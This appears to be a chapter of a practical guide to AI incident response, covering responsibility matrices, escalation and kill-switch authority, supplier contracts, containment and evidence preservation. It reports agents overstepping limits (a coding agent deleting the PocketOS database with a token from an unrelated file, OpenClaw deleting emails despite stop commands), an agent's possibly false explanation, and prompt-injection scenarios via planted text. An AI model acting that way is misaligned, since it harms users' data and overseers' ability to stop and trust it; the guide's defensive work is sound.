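A responsibility matrix, often called a RACI chart, lists activities down one side and roles across the top, with a letter in each cell. The Coalition for Secure AI defines the *responsible* person as the one who does the work, the *accountable* person as the one who has the final say, a *consulted* person as someone who gives input and expertise, and an *informed* person as someone who is kept up to date. In practice, people wait for a consulted person's answer before they act, but they can tell an informed person afterwards.

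The Coalition offers this example and tells organisations to adapt it:

| Activity | Incident lead | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
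| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

**Declaring the incident.** The engineer proposes declaring an incident, and the lead makes the final decision. This works when an engineer is the first to see the problem. The complaint about the pension fee arrives in customer service, where no engineer will see it unless somebody forwards it, so whoever is on duty to receive reports should be responsible for the declaration.

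The engineer both carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it, which happens in no other row. An engineer who built the system would then be judging their own design, with the lead only giving input. Making the lead accountable here too would be safer.

**Taking the model offline.** In this row, the lead decides and the engineer acts, after consulting legal. If an agent is still emailing client files at nine in the evening, nobody should wait for a lawyer to call back, even though the lawyer may know that a customer contract promises the service will be available or that a careless shutdown would destroy evidence. The row also omits the business owner, who knows what a shutdown will cost.

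Legal has the final say on external communications and the communications team writes them, which is sensible. But the engineer is only informed, and someone needs to check a claim such as "the error affected one customer" before the statement goes out.

**The post-mortem report** has the most balanced row. Its main gap is again the business owner, who will have to deal with the effects of its recommendations.

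The most questionable entry in the matrix is in the first row, where legal is only "informed". If the pension chatbot goes down for an hour and customers see an error message, a lawyer can read about it the next morning without harm. In the case of the wrong fee, a legal deadline may already be running by then, and a helpful employee may have promised a customer in writing that the £25 will stand. The Coalition's own framework says elsewhere that reporting timelines are strict and that organisations need legal counsel to understand them fully. OWASP brings legal in immediately for incidents at its top two levels. And if Mayer Brown is right that the category can decide which duties apply, declaring an incident is partly a legal act.

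The Coalition has a good argument for keeping legal "informed" rather than "consulted". Consulting a lawyer before declaring an incident would bring legal in sooner, but staff would declare later and less often, which would defeat the purpose of declaring on suspicion. It would be better to leave the row alone and add a new one, "Assess legal duties", for which legal is responsible and which starts within an hour of any declaration involving someone outside the organisation. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* (2026), Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, recommends basing escalation on regulatory as well as technical severity, which would bring legal in early in the wrong-fee incident.

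### The chief AI officer's confirmation flow

Some organisations have a chief AI officer, a senior manager in charge of how they use AI. Appendix A of the Japan AI Safety Institute's approach book contains a "confirmation flow" for this person, consisting of five yes-or-no questions:

1. Do you understand how AI risks affect your business?
2. Do you recognise that AI needs monitoring and control?
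3. Do you understand why responding to AI incidents works better across organisations and the whole supply chain?
4. Do you recognise the need to give incident response resources?
5. Have you pictured a response capability that fits your AI operations, including those in your supply chain?

Each yes leads to the next question, and each no leads to the chapter or section that explains the point. After five yeses, the officer considers adopting the institute's scheme in full.

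The flow works as a reading guide for a manager who has yet to set anything up, but despite its name it is of no use during an incident, because it contains no contacts, times or decisions. Its weakness is that all five questions test only understanding, so a well-read officer could pass without knowing how to stop a system. Many professionals seem to be in that position. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, security and related fields, and found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting AI down or overriding it, according to ISACA's later account of the poll. These answers measure only what respondents know. An auditor may be unaware of a switch that the engineers use every month, but so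 may the person who has to stop a system at night.

A chief AI officer could make the second question harder to pass by rewording it to ask who can stop the mailbox assistant tonight and how long it took the last time somebody tried.

### An escalation table and the power to switch off

The table below gives times for each of the four severity levels from the previous section. No standard sets these times, and each organisation should replace them with ones it can meet. The fifteen minutes allowed for starting to contain a critical incident comes from OWASP's worked example.

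| Level | Whom to reach, and by when | Who may switch off what without asking | Other powers agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Business owner by the end of the next working day | Any user may stop the agent's current task | The owner may close the record |
| Moderate | Incident lead, business owner and engineer within four hours. If anyone outside is affected, legal within an hour and the client relationship owner the same day | The business owner or engineer may switch off one function, such as sending email | The owner may make refunds up to a manager's normal limit |
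| High | Incident lead within 15 minutes. Business owner, engineer, security, privacy, legal, client relationship owner and supplier within an hour. Senior management the same day | The lead or the engineer on call may switch off the whole system | The lead may take staff off other work. Legal may suspend routine deletion of records |
| Critical | Everyone listed for High, plus communications, by telephone at once. Containment starts within 15 minutes. Senior management hears within 30 minutes | Anyone on the on-call list may switch off the system and all others with the same set-up | The lead may hire outside specialists up to an agreed sum |

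The third column matters most because if the person on call has to find and persuade two managers, the fifteen minutes will run out before anyone has touched the system. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the incident response policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down technology. OWASP assigns the kill switch decision to a "model governance lead", a post that few accounting firms have.

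It makes sense to let fairly junior people switch an AI system off and to require more senior approval for switching it back on. If someone stops the mailbox assistant needlessly, forty managers spend a morning finding their own attachments, but leaving it running when it should be stopped could send a client's files to a stranger. For the same reason, anyone who notices harm in progress can stop the system before the incident has been given a severity level.

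The argument is weaker for systems that are dangerous or very expensive to stop suddenly. An agent that schedules hospital transport or releases payroll may do more harm by stopping halfway than by finishing badly. Senior management should name these systems in advance and decide who may stop each one and what staff will do instead. The people in the table can switch off any system not on that list. Without the list, staff may assume that they always need permission to switch a system off.

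The on-call manager needs an administrator's login for the assistant as well as the authority to act, and must have used the login at least once. If the only login belongs to an engineer who is on a flight, the manager cannot exercise that authority.

The Harcourt email starts at Critical, so the operations manager switches off all forty assistants before the calls begin. The wrong pension fee is a High incident, so the lead may switch off the whole chatbot, but would probably block only questions about fees.

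### How escalation fails

Often nobody knows who owns the system. In the ISACA poll, a fifth of respondents did not know who was accountable for AI applications, according to OODA Loop's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*. At the accounting firm, a partner may have bought the assistant and the IT contractor may have connected it, while the managers use it every day. Each can reasonably believe that someone else is dealing with the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to settle ownership between the security team and the application team in advance. Naming one owner for each system in the inventory would be enough, provided that someone updates the entry when that person leaves.

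Fear of blame delays reports that staff could have made in minutes. The manager who typed "get the Harcourt papers ready" may expect to be asked why the instruction was so vague, and may quietly try to recall the email before reporting it. Microsoft's security team says organisations should expect staff to raise the alarm early and not penalise them for it. OWASP recommends an anonymous reporting channel. That helps when an employee suspects a problem with a project that a senior colleague backs, but it works badly as the main route because responders cannot ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. A written promise that nobody will be disciplined for an honest mistake reported the same day would probably do more to encourage early reports. Human resources need not be involved unless there are signs that someone caused the incident on purpose.

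Mayer Brown adds that incentives to adopt AI quickly can create pressure from higher up against a proper response. For example, a director who has just announced the new assistant to clients has a reason to hope the incident is minor.

The third failure, which can look like diligence, is that the person who ran the agent notices something is wrong, keeps the session open and investigates alone. They ask the agent what it did and tell it to put things right. But the agent still has its credentials, so each new instruction can cause another action, and its explanation may be false, as in the Replit deletion. Meanwhile, nobody checks the other mailboxes. Even an honest person in this position has an interest in what the investigation finds.

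The person using the agent should stop it, leave the session as it is and call the lead. The lead should interview them early, because they are the best witness to what they asked for and expected, but they should not run the investigation.

### The chain of suppliers

An AI system used at work commonly depends on four organisations. The model developer trains the language model and runs or licenses it. The application vendor builds the product around the model, including its instructions and tools. The cloud host runs the servers and stores the data. The user organisation connects the product to its files and gives it permissions. One company may fill two or three of these roles.

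The Japan AI Safety Institute uses a fictional case to show what can go wrong between an organisation and its suppliers. Company A develops an AI model, Company B provides an agent based on it, and Company C uses the agent to plan production and order shipments. A hidden instruction in an outside report leads the agent to order a shipment that nobody approved. The warehouse line starts in the middle of the night, and the goods have left by the time C's staff notice. When C asks its suppliers what happened, A replies that its model is normal, and B replies that there was an unexpected command. C never finds the cause, comes to see AI as a risk and goes back to its old systems. The institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) swaps A's and B's replies, but the outcome for C is no better.

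Both replies can be true. The model produced a plausible response to the text it received, and B's software carried out a properly formed request. A cloud host could also have told C that its servers ran all night and accepted a valid credential, and C's own staff could say that they used the agent as B intended. C would therefore learn more by asking each company what its part received and passed on between, say, 1.50 and 2.20 that morning than by asking whether its part worked.

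| Organisation | What to ask for | What "our part worked" may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model version in use, recent changes to it, and whether other customers report the same behaviour | The model answered the text it received |
| Application vendor | The instructions and settings in force, the sequence of tool calls, and a way to disable a tool at once | The software ran the request that the model produced |
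| Cloud host | Access records, a stop to any scheduled deletion, and whether lost data is recoverable | The servers ran and the credential was valid |
| User organisation | Who set the permissions, what the user asked for, and who could approve the action | Staff followed the vendor's instructions |

The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a general division of responsibility. Providers are responsible for model robustness, infrastructure security and standard safeguards, while consumers manage prompts and context, filter at the application level and detect incidents. But the Coalition counts "agent developers" as providers and "application developers" as consumers, and Company B is both. The division therefore does not settle whether B or C should have screened the outside reports, which the two would dispute.

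C should first call whichever company can stop or reverse the harm, even if another seems more at fault. In a real case from April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes a chain of suppliers much like C's: a model from Anthropic, the coding tool Cursor and the cloud host Railway. Only Railway held the deleted data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database, but its chief executive later told Crane that it had. The first person to answer at a supplier may say no only because they don't know of a way, so it is worth asking for someone more senior.

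Most user organisations have no contract with the model developer and have to go through the vendor. They should ask the vendor to confirm when it passed the question on and to whom.

### Contract terms that settle this beforehand

Nelson and colleagues say that contracts with service providers should clearly define who is responsible for what, including how information flows and what authority the provider has to act on the customer's behalf. For instance, a provider might immediately deactivate a service to contain an incident. Company C would have welcomed this from B at two in the morning, but might have been furious if a false alarm had led B to stop the whole factory. The contract can name the functions that B may suspend without calling first.

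Several other terms would have helped C:

- **Access to logs.** The contract should say which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how many hours it has to hand them over. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" leaves all of this open.
- **Notice periods.** The supplier should report incidents in its own systems soon enough for the customer to meet its own deadlines. If C has promised its clients notice within 24 hours, a supplier with three days to tell C makes that promise impossible to keep. Advance notice of model changes belongs here too.
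- **Named contacts.** C needs a role and a telephone number that somebody answers at night, with a deputy. A general support form will put the incident in a queue behind forgotten passwords.
- **Duties along the chain.** B should have to obtain the same cooperation from A, since C has no contract with A to rely on.

For large organisations, OWASP also suggests standing agreements with cloud providers on isolating a model quickly.

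The user has the strongest reason to insist on such terms, because it may have to answer for the agent's action whatever its suppliers say. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites a model law on automated contracts from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Article 7 of the model law attributes an automated system's action to whoever the parties' agreed procedure specifies or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. For the night shipment, that would probably be C. Article 8 makes an exception if C could not reasonably have expected the action and the recipient knew or should have known this. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but the institute worries that responsibility could fall disproportionately on users, since people widely assume that users know AI is unpredictable.

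A ten-person accounting firm will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still read them before buying, choose a product that lets customers export their own logs, and ring the support number one evening to see whether anyone answers. If nobody does, the firm should not let the assistant send email unsupervised.

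## Stopping the harm and undoing what can be undone

An on-call manager with the login and the authority to switch off the mailbox assistant still has to decide how much of it to switch off. In ordinary computer security, containment often means isolating a machine or part of a network. That would achieve little in the Harcourt case if the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, because it could still send mail after the manager's laptop was unplugged. In an abstract printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containment for agents has to limit what the agent is authorised to do rather than isolate network segments.

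### Six measures, from narrow to broad

| Measure | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for one kind of action | New actions of that kind, such as emails to outside addresses, until a person agrees | Every other kind of action, including deletions |
| Disable one tool | The agent's use of that tool | Its other tools, some of which may achieve the same result |
| Revoke one credential | Any new action that depends on the credential, whichever program attempts it | Actions under other credentials, and sometimes sessions that are already open |
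| Pause queued and scheduled jobs | Work that has not started | The step in progress, and jobs in other companies' systems |
| Stop the agent | New decisions by that agent | Jobs it has handed over, other agents it has started, and forwarding rules or accounts it has created |
| Take the service offline | All use of the service by anyone | Emails already sent, answers customers have saved, and other systems that use the same documents |

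AI Investigations advises taking the mildest measure that stops the harm. Its playbook draws on published cases and, by its own account, has not yet been tested in a real incident, but the advice is sound as long as responders can tell whether the harm has stopped. If they can't, they should take a broader measure and narrow it later.

An approval requirement works only if software outside the model enforces it, because an agent may not follow a line in its system prompt telling it to ask first. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a stricter version in which operators switch an agent that behaves suspiciously to a dry-run mode, where it proposes actions but none of them takes effect. In this mode, the accounting firm's managers could still use the assistant to find documents and draft emails.

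Disabling the agent's email tool is less reliable if the agent also has a command line, because it can write its own requests to the mail service. Revoking the credential blocks those requests too. Someone should revoke it at the service that accepts it, since copies elsewhere will still work if it is only removed from the agent's settings. Two complications are common. If the agent logs in as the manager, revoking the login also locks the manager out. The agent may also be able to read other credentials in files or old messages, so the person revoking them needs a list of everything it could reach.

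Scheduled work is easy to forget because nobody is watching it. If a partner once asked the assistant to email a monthly summary to clients, that job may still run on Friday even if nobody opens the assistant. After stopping an agent, responders should also search for anything it set up itself. AI Investigations lists scheduled tasks, further agents, cloud jobs, new accounts and webhooks (automatic messages one service sends another when something happens).

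Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create new problems. Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the same NIST workshop that responders may have to choose between stopping an agent mid-task, rolling back a model version and isolating a document collection that other systems depend on. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a client's records to a new database, it leaves two incomplete sets. A person then has to establish which records moved before anyone restarts the agent or repeats the job.

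For a chatbot that only answers questions, the narrow measures apply to content instead. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarantining the data source when a system searches documents before it answers. The pension administrator could remove the old price list, or have the software reply to every question about fees with a link to the current schedule. A filter on the word "fee" would miss a customer who asks how much of their pension will be left after the transfer, so staff need to test the filter with several wordings before they rely on it.

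### Why closing the chat window may stop nothing

Closing a chat window may not stop the agent, because the program often runs on a server elsewhere. Typing "stop" is more useful, but the model receives the message as ordinary text. The agent may not read it until the current tool call has finished, and may carry on even then.

In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an agent called OpenClaw began trying to delete emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue had connected the agent to her inbox and told it to seek approval before acting. She said it lost that instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent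 from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

The explanation about compaction is Yue's own reconstruction. Whatever the cause, the commands in the chat failed, and ending the program on its host worked. AI Investigations suggests telling an agent once to stop, for the record, while cutting off its access by other means. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants a separate control interface with higher privileges that would still work when the agent malfunctions. For a firm that buys its assistant from a vendor, that interface is usually the administrator's console, so the on-call manager needs to know how to reach it from a phone.

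### Observability and controllability

The Japanese institute explains the choice between narrow and broad containment with two properties of an AI system. *Observability* is the extent to which people can monitor the basis for its decisions, its internal state and its data flows in real time. *Controllability* is the degree to which they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour. Together the two give four quadrants:

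| | Responders can control the system | Responders cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **They can see what it is doing** | *Ideal*: they find the faulty part and stop only that | *Limited control*: they recognise the problem but cannot intervene |
| **They cannot see what it is doing** | *Limited observation*: they can stop it but do not know which part is at fault, so they stop too much | *Unmanaged*: the most dangerous situation |

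The institute's argument about needless shutdowns concerns the "limited observation" quadrant. Conventional containment isolates a unit such as a server, an application or an account, which works because engineers know how the parts fit together. The parts behind an AI system's answer can change between requests, as the model draws on different documents and outside services. If the records show only the question and the answer, responders cannot tell which part to isolate, so the only safe choice is to switch everything off. In the institute's example, a document collection contains personal information by mistake, and the whole system may have to go offline if nobody can identify and block the file.

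The evidence for this is thin, since the institute relies on invented scenarios and does not count real shutdowns. In one scenario, an attacker plants text in a company's FAQ, and the company's call-centre AI starts telling customers that returns are free. The company suspends its use of AI. With better monitoring, it would have switched to a backup FAQ and kept using the AI.

The reasoning is convincing for a case like the pension fee. A log of which document each answer came from would lead staff to the old price list within minutes, and the chatbot could stay online. But a shutdown that looks needless afterwards may have been right at the time. The accounting firm should switch off all forty assistants if it cannot see what they have sent. A searchable mail log would then let it switch most of them back on the same evening. Seeing what the assistants did is also of little use if the vendor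 provides only one switch for the whole product, which is worth checking before buying it.

### A plan for the weeks before anyone knows the cause

Switching a system off may be enough for the first evening, but finding the cause can take much longer. Brennen therefore recommends that every AI system have a *short-term containment plan* before deployment, covering what to do with the system during the weeks when the cause is still unknown. Microsoft's security team warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating one defect, and that the response must not wait for certainty.

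The plan therefore has to describe an arrangement the business can live with for a month. For the accounting firm's assistant, it could fit on half a page:

- The assistant may search and draft but not send, delete or share files. The administrator removes those permissions in the mail service.
- Managers send their own emails and check every attachment against the client's name.
- The operations manager looks through the assistant's activity each afternoon and switches it off entirely if it attempts a blocked action.
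- The incident lead reviews the restrictions every Monday.

A plan for the pension chatbot would also need to estimate how many of the extra calls the call centre could handle if the chatbot went offline. If the centre could handle only half, the administrator needs to know that before promising to take the chatbot offline.

Brennen also wants an organisation's policy to cover "surveillance vs. interdiction", or when to keep watching a faulty system and when to step in. Watching can reveal the cause, and AI Investigations suggests observing an agent for sixty seconds, if that is safe, before cutting it off. Sixty seconds seems too long for an agent that can send, delete or pay. A dry-run mode lets people watch for as long as they like, because nothing the agent proposes takes effect.

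### Containing the system without destroying the evidence

For a language model with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI's framework lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as containment measures. The same table row calls for "forensic copies before containment", so responders who reset or purge first would erase the material they were supposed to copy.

There are good reasons both to clear the agent's memory and conversation and to preserve them. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the agent's stored memory, or the agent has saved a mistaken rule, the problem can return in every new session until someone removes it. But the memory and conversation may also be the only record of what the agent had in its context when it acted. Clearing them could prevent another wrong email but leave nobody able to explain why the agent sent the earlier one.

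Isolating the session, a third measure in the Coalition's list, largely avoids the problem. Staff can set the old memory aside and start any new session with an empty one, so that the agent no longer uses the suspect material but investigators still have it. Staff should also disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deleting an account can also delete its records.

Copying evidence before containing the agent can't be an absolute rule either. Nobody should spend ten minutes exporting a conversation while the agent emails more client files. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credential at the mail service first, because this stops the agent sending email and leaves its memory intact. If that fails, a technician can suspend the program, which freezes it and preserves its working memory. Killing the program comes last because it destroys that memory. Most customers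 of a hosted product cannot suspend anything themselves, so they should export the conversation if they can and ask the vendor to preserve the rest.

While the harm continues, the order is:

1. Protect anyone in physical danger, whatever happens to the evidence.
2. Revoke the credential or block the tool through which the agent is acting, and write down the time.
3. If the harm continues, suspend the agent. Kill it only if suspending it is impossible or too slow, after photographing the screen if there is time.
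4. Pause queued and scheduled jobs, and look for anything else the agent has started.
5. Check the mail log, database or payment system for new actions. An agent that has gone quiet may only be waiting.
6. Begin the most urgent reversals while someone else copies the records.

If the harm has already stopped, there is time to be more careful:

1. Leave the session as it is, and do not ask the agent to explain or repair anything.
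2. Suspend its credentials and scheduled jobs so that it cannot start again.
3. Find out which chance of reversal will expire first. Save the affected record, then act on it.
4. Copy the remaining evidence.
5. Reverse everything else.
6. Clear the agent's memory only after someone has checked that the copies open.

### Reversing each type of action

Deleted data is often recoverable for a limited time. Staff should first suspend any job that empties the trash or removes old backups, then ask the host whether it holds copies that the customer cannot see. They should restore the data to a separate location and compare it with the current data, because restoring directly over a damaged database can destroy evidence and any work done since the deletion.

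An overwritten record is hard to notice because it still looks normal. If the old value survives in a version history or audit log, staff can restore it in the affected records alone. Rolling the whole database back to the previous night would fix a supplier's wrong address, for example, but also erase a day of genuine orders. After the correction, someone has to check what used the wrong value before it was fixed.

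Recall features for email rarely work once a message has left the organisation. If the agent sent a link rather than an attachment, the file's owner can withdraw access at once. Otherwise somebody has to phone the recipient and ask them to delete the files without opening or forwarding them, and to confirm in writing that they have done so. The Harcourt files were sent as attachments, so the firm depends on the lender's cooperation.

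If the agent made a payment, the organisation should call the bank first, which may be able to cancel the payment if it has not yet cleared. Once it has cleared, the organisation can usually recover the money only through a dispute or with the recipient's agreement. If the agent bought something, the organisation should also cancel the order, or the goods may arrive with an invoice. Nobody should repeat a payment whose status is unknown.

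Whoever controls a published text can take it down, after saving a copy and recording its address and the time. Other people may already have copied it, and removing it does not correct what readers already believe, so retraction is a separate task.

### The PocketOS deletion

The data deleted at PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, at first seemed impossible to recover but was fully recovered within days. Accounts written at different times therefore contradict each other, and the most useful sources are the statements of PocketOS's founder and of its hosting company, Railway.

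Crane, the founder, published his account on Saturday 25 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed an access token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

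The agent used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding both the live database and its backups. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

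Railway later said, however, that it had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen, and Abdelwahab does not say outright which copy the data came from. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane also says the data has been restored.

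The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on the Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, when the story was already in the news. Its AI-generated summary also mentions a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The data loss was real on the Saturday but not permanent. The 30 hours are how long Crane had waited for an answer from Railway when he wrote, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

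Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that they could be limited to as little as a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. A token limited to the staging environment might have saved the live database, although the project tokens Abdelwahab describes only restrict where a token works, not whether it can delete data.

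The incident lasted nine seconds, too short for anyone to notice the deletion and revoke the token. An approval step or a token with narrower permissions could have prevented it, and a delay before permanent deletion could have made it easy to undo. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface. The agent's written "confession" drew much of the attention but did not help recover the data.

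Other customers cannot count on the same rescue. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad (2026) asked Railway to check its disaster backups as it had for PocketOS. A customer in this position should ask about disaster backups by name. Keeping a separate copy with another company, under a credential that no agent can read, would be safer still.

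### Automatic response inside the agent

Software might respond faster than a person to an agent that can do its damage in nine seconds. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built and tested a system that makes the agent check and repair its own actions.

Each AIR rule has three parts. The *trigger* names a tool, the *check* describes an incident in ordinary language, and the *remedy* specifies the response. For example, an agent preparing a report might copy a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Running code triggers the rule, and the agent then checks the folder for sensitive files. If it finds one, it deletes the copy, looks for others and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, that blocks similar plans before they run.

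The researchers gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the repair had worked. Adding up the published results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
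|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 scored |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The study reports success rates above 90% for detection and repair, and the totals support this. But the repair score for the code agent excludes 445 incidents, nearly four-fifths of the total, because the researchers treated those categories of incident as irreversible. They include deleting sensitive files and posting them online, the categories closest to the PocketOS deletion and the Harcourt email. AIR can only try to prevent such incidents from happening again.

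When the researchers ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 in the first run to 6 in the second and none in the third as the agent added guardrails. Because the tasks were repeated, this shows that the agent can avoid known mistakes, which is easier than recognising new ones.

The study also tested what happens when an agent has to work out its own repair, as it would if an employee just told it to "put that right". Without a written remedy, the robot's success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. Both also took longer. This supports writing the repair steps in advance, whether a person or a program will carry them out. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file, and the researchers conclude that people need to check them.

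AIR took about seven to twelve seconds on average to detect an incident and another ten to twenty-six to repair it. That is reasonably fast, but it would not have saved PocketOS, because AIR begins its check only after the action has finished. On harmless tasks, the extra checks made the robot and browser agents take about 40% longer.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, which is encouraging, but a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5% could still produce that result by chance. At that rate, an assistant handling 200 tasks a day would wrongly stop about seven times a day. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for other reasons, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in longer tasks that go well.

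The main difficulty for an organisation is that AIR relies on the agent that has just gone wrong. The same model judges whether there was an incident and carries out the remedy. Xiao and colleagues accept that reliability can suffer on complex tasks and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. The agent also needs its tools and credentials to make the repair, but containment usually starts by taking them away. Some remedies also destroy evidence. In one example, the agent opens a fraudulent email and then deletes it from the inbox.

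AIR seems best suited to small, reversible mistakes inside a test environment or a single folder, with every repair recorded in a log the agent cannot change. If an agent has emailed a client's files to a stranger, a person should revoke its access and make the repairs.

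## What evidence to keep and how

After the operations manager has switched off the mailbox assistants, the mail log still shows that the Harcourt email went from the manager's account to the lender's address with nine attachments, and when it was sent. It doesn't show whether the manager asked for the email, why the assistant picked two files belonging to another client, or whether one of the files contained a hidden instruction. To answer those questions, the firm needs the model's input text and a record of each step before the send command, though some of this evidence may already be lost.

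### Why a log of the final action is not enough

Repeating the request rarely fills the gap in the evidence. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) is a forensic study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted emails from Summer Yue's inbox. The researchers held constant everything they could control, yet identical requests for a reminder left different traces. OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file that it rereads at intervals. If the accounting firm repeats the manager's request and the assistant puts nine files in a folder, the firm will know that the assistant can do this, but still won't know what it did on the day of the incident.

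Replaying an incident faithfully requires far more than the user's words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the model version, settings and random seed, the state of the document collection and tools, and any updates the supplier has made since. The supplier may also route requests to different models without telling the customer.

The context is the hardest part to recover because the software assembles it afresh for each request. The assembled text usually disappears when the request ends unless something saves it. The conversation on the manager's screen is not a substitute, because it can look complete to the manager and still omit most of the model's input.

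### The evidence and where to find it

The table below combines the information needs that Ezell and colleagues identify, the reporting scheme in *Beyond Predictable Paths* and the log fields that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The times are typical, and each organisation should check them for its own products.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Where it sits | How soon it may disappear | Who holds it |
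|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts and system instructions | What did people ask for, and which standing rules applied? | Conversation history; the product's configuration | When a user deletes the chat or the vendor edits the instructions | User organisation for prompts; vendor for most system instructions |
| Full context | What text did the model have when it acted? | Server memory, or a log if someone set one up | Often at the end of the request | Vendor, if anyone |
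| Model name and version | Which model produced the output? | Request log; vendor's change notes | Hard to establish after an unannounced update | Model developer and vendor |
| Settings | How random was the output, and which tools were switched on? | Administrator's console; vendor's configuration | At the next change | Vendor; user organisation's administrator |
| Reasoning text | What steps did the model write out before it acted? | Session record, often only as a summary | With the session | Model developer; others may have the summary |
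| Tool calls and replies | What did the agent request, and what came back? | Session record; vendor's log | From hours to months | Whoever runs the agent |
| Memory before and after | What had the agent stored earlier, and did the incident change it? | Memory files or the vendor's database | At the next session | Whoever runs the agent |
| Retrieved documents | Which source did a wrong statement come from? | Document collection and its search index | When someone corrects or re-indexes it | Usually the user organisation |
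| Identities and permissions | Under whose account did the agent act, and what could it reach? | Identity service; administrator's console | As soon as someone revokes access | User organisation |
| Approval records | Did anyone entitled to approve the action do so? | Approval screen, email, staff chat | When staff chats expire; memories fade in days | User organisation |
| Outputs that recipients saw | What did the client, court or public actually read? | Recipient's mailbox; web page | When someone deletes or corrects it | Recipient; user organisation |
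| Logs of the systems acted on | What really changed? | Mail log, database audit log, bank records | Varies, sometimes days | User organisation and its service suppliers |

Responders often destroy two of these items themselves. Revoking the assistant's permissions clears the screen that listed them, and deleting the old price list removes the document that would explain the £25. Responders should save a copy of each first, unless harm is still going on.

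The organisation using an AI system can usually show what happened, but the supplier tends to hold the best evidence of why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial advice firm whose agent starts recommending a fraudulent product. The firm has prompts, documents and tool records, which support a medium-confidence conclusion. The model's developer can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. By the time a regulator arrives, the developer has updated the model, and the regulator has only transcripts.

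The model version recorded in a log is only the supplier's statement of what ran. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact version, settings and documents used to produce it, but such links are not yet standard. Until they are, the firm should write down the version the product displays on the day and ask the supplier to confirm it in writing.

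### Where the published lists differ

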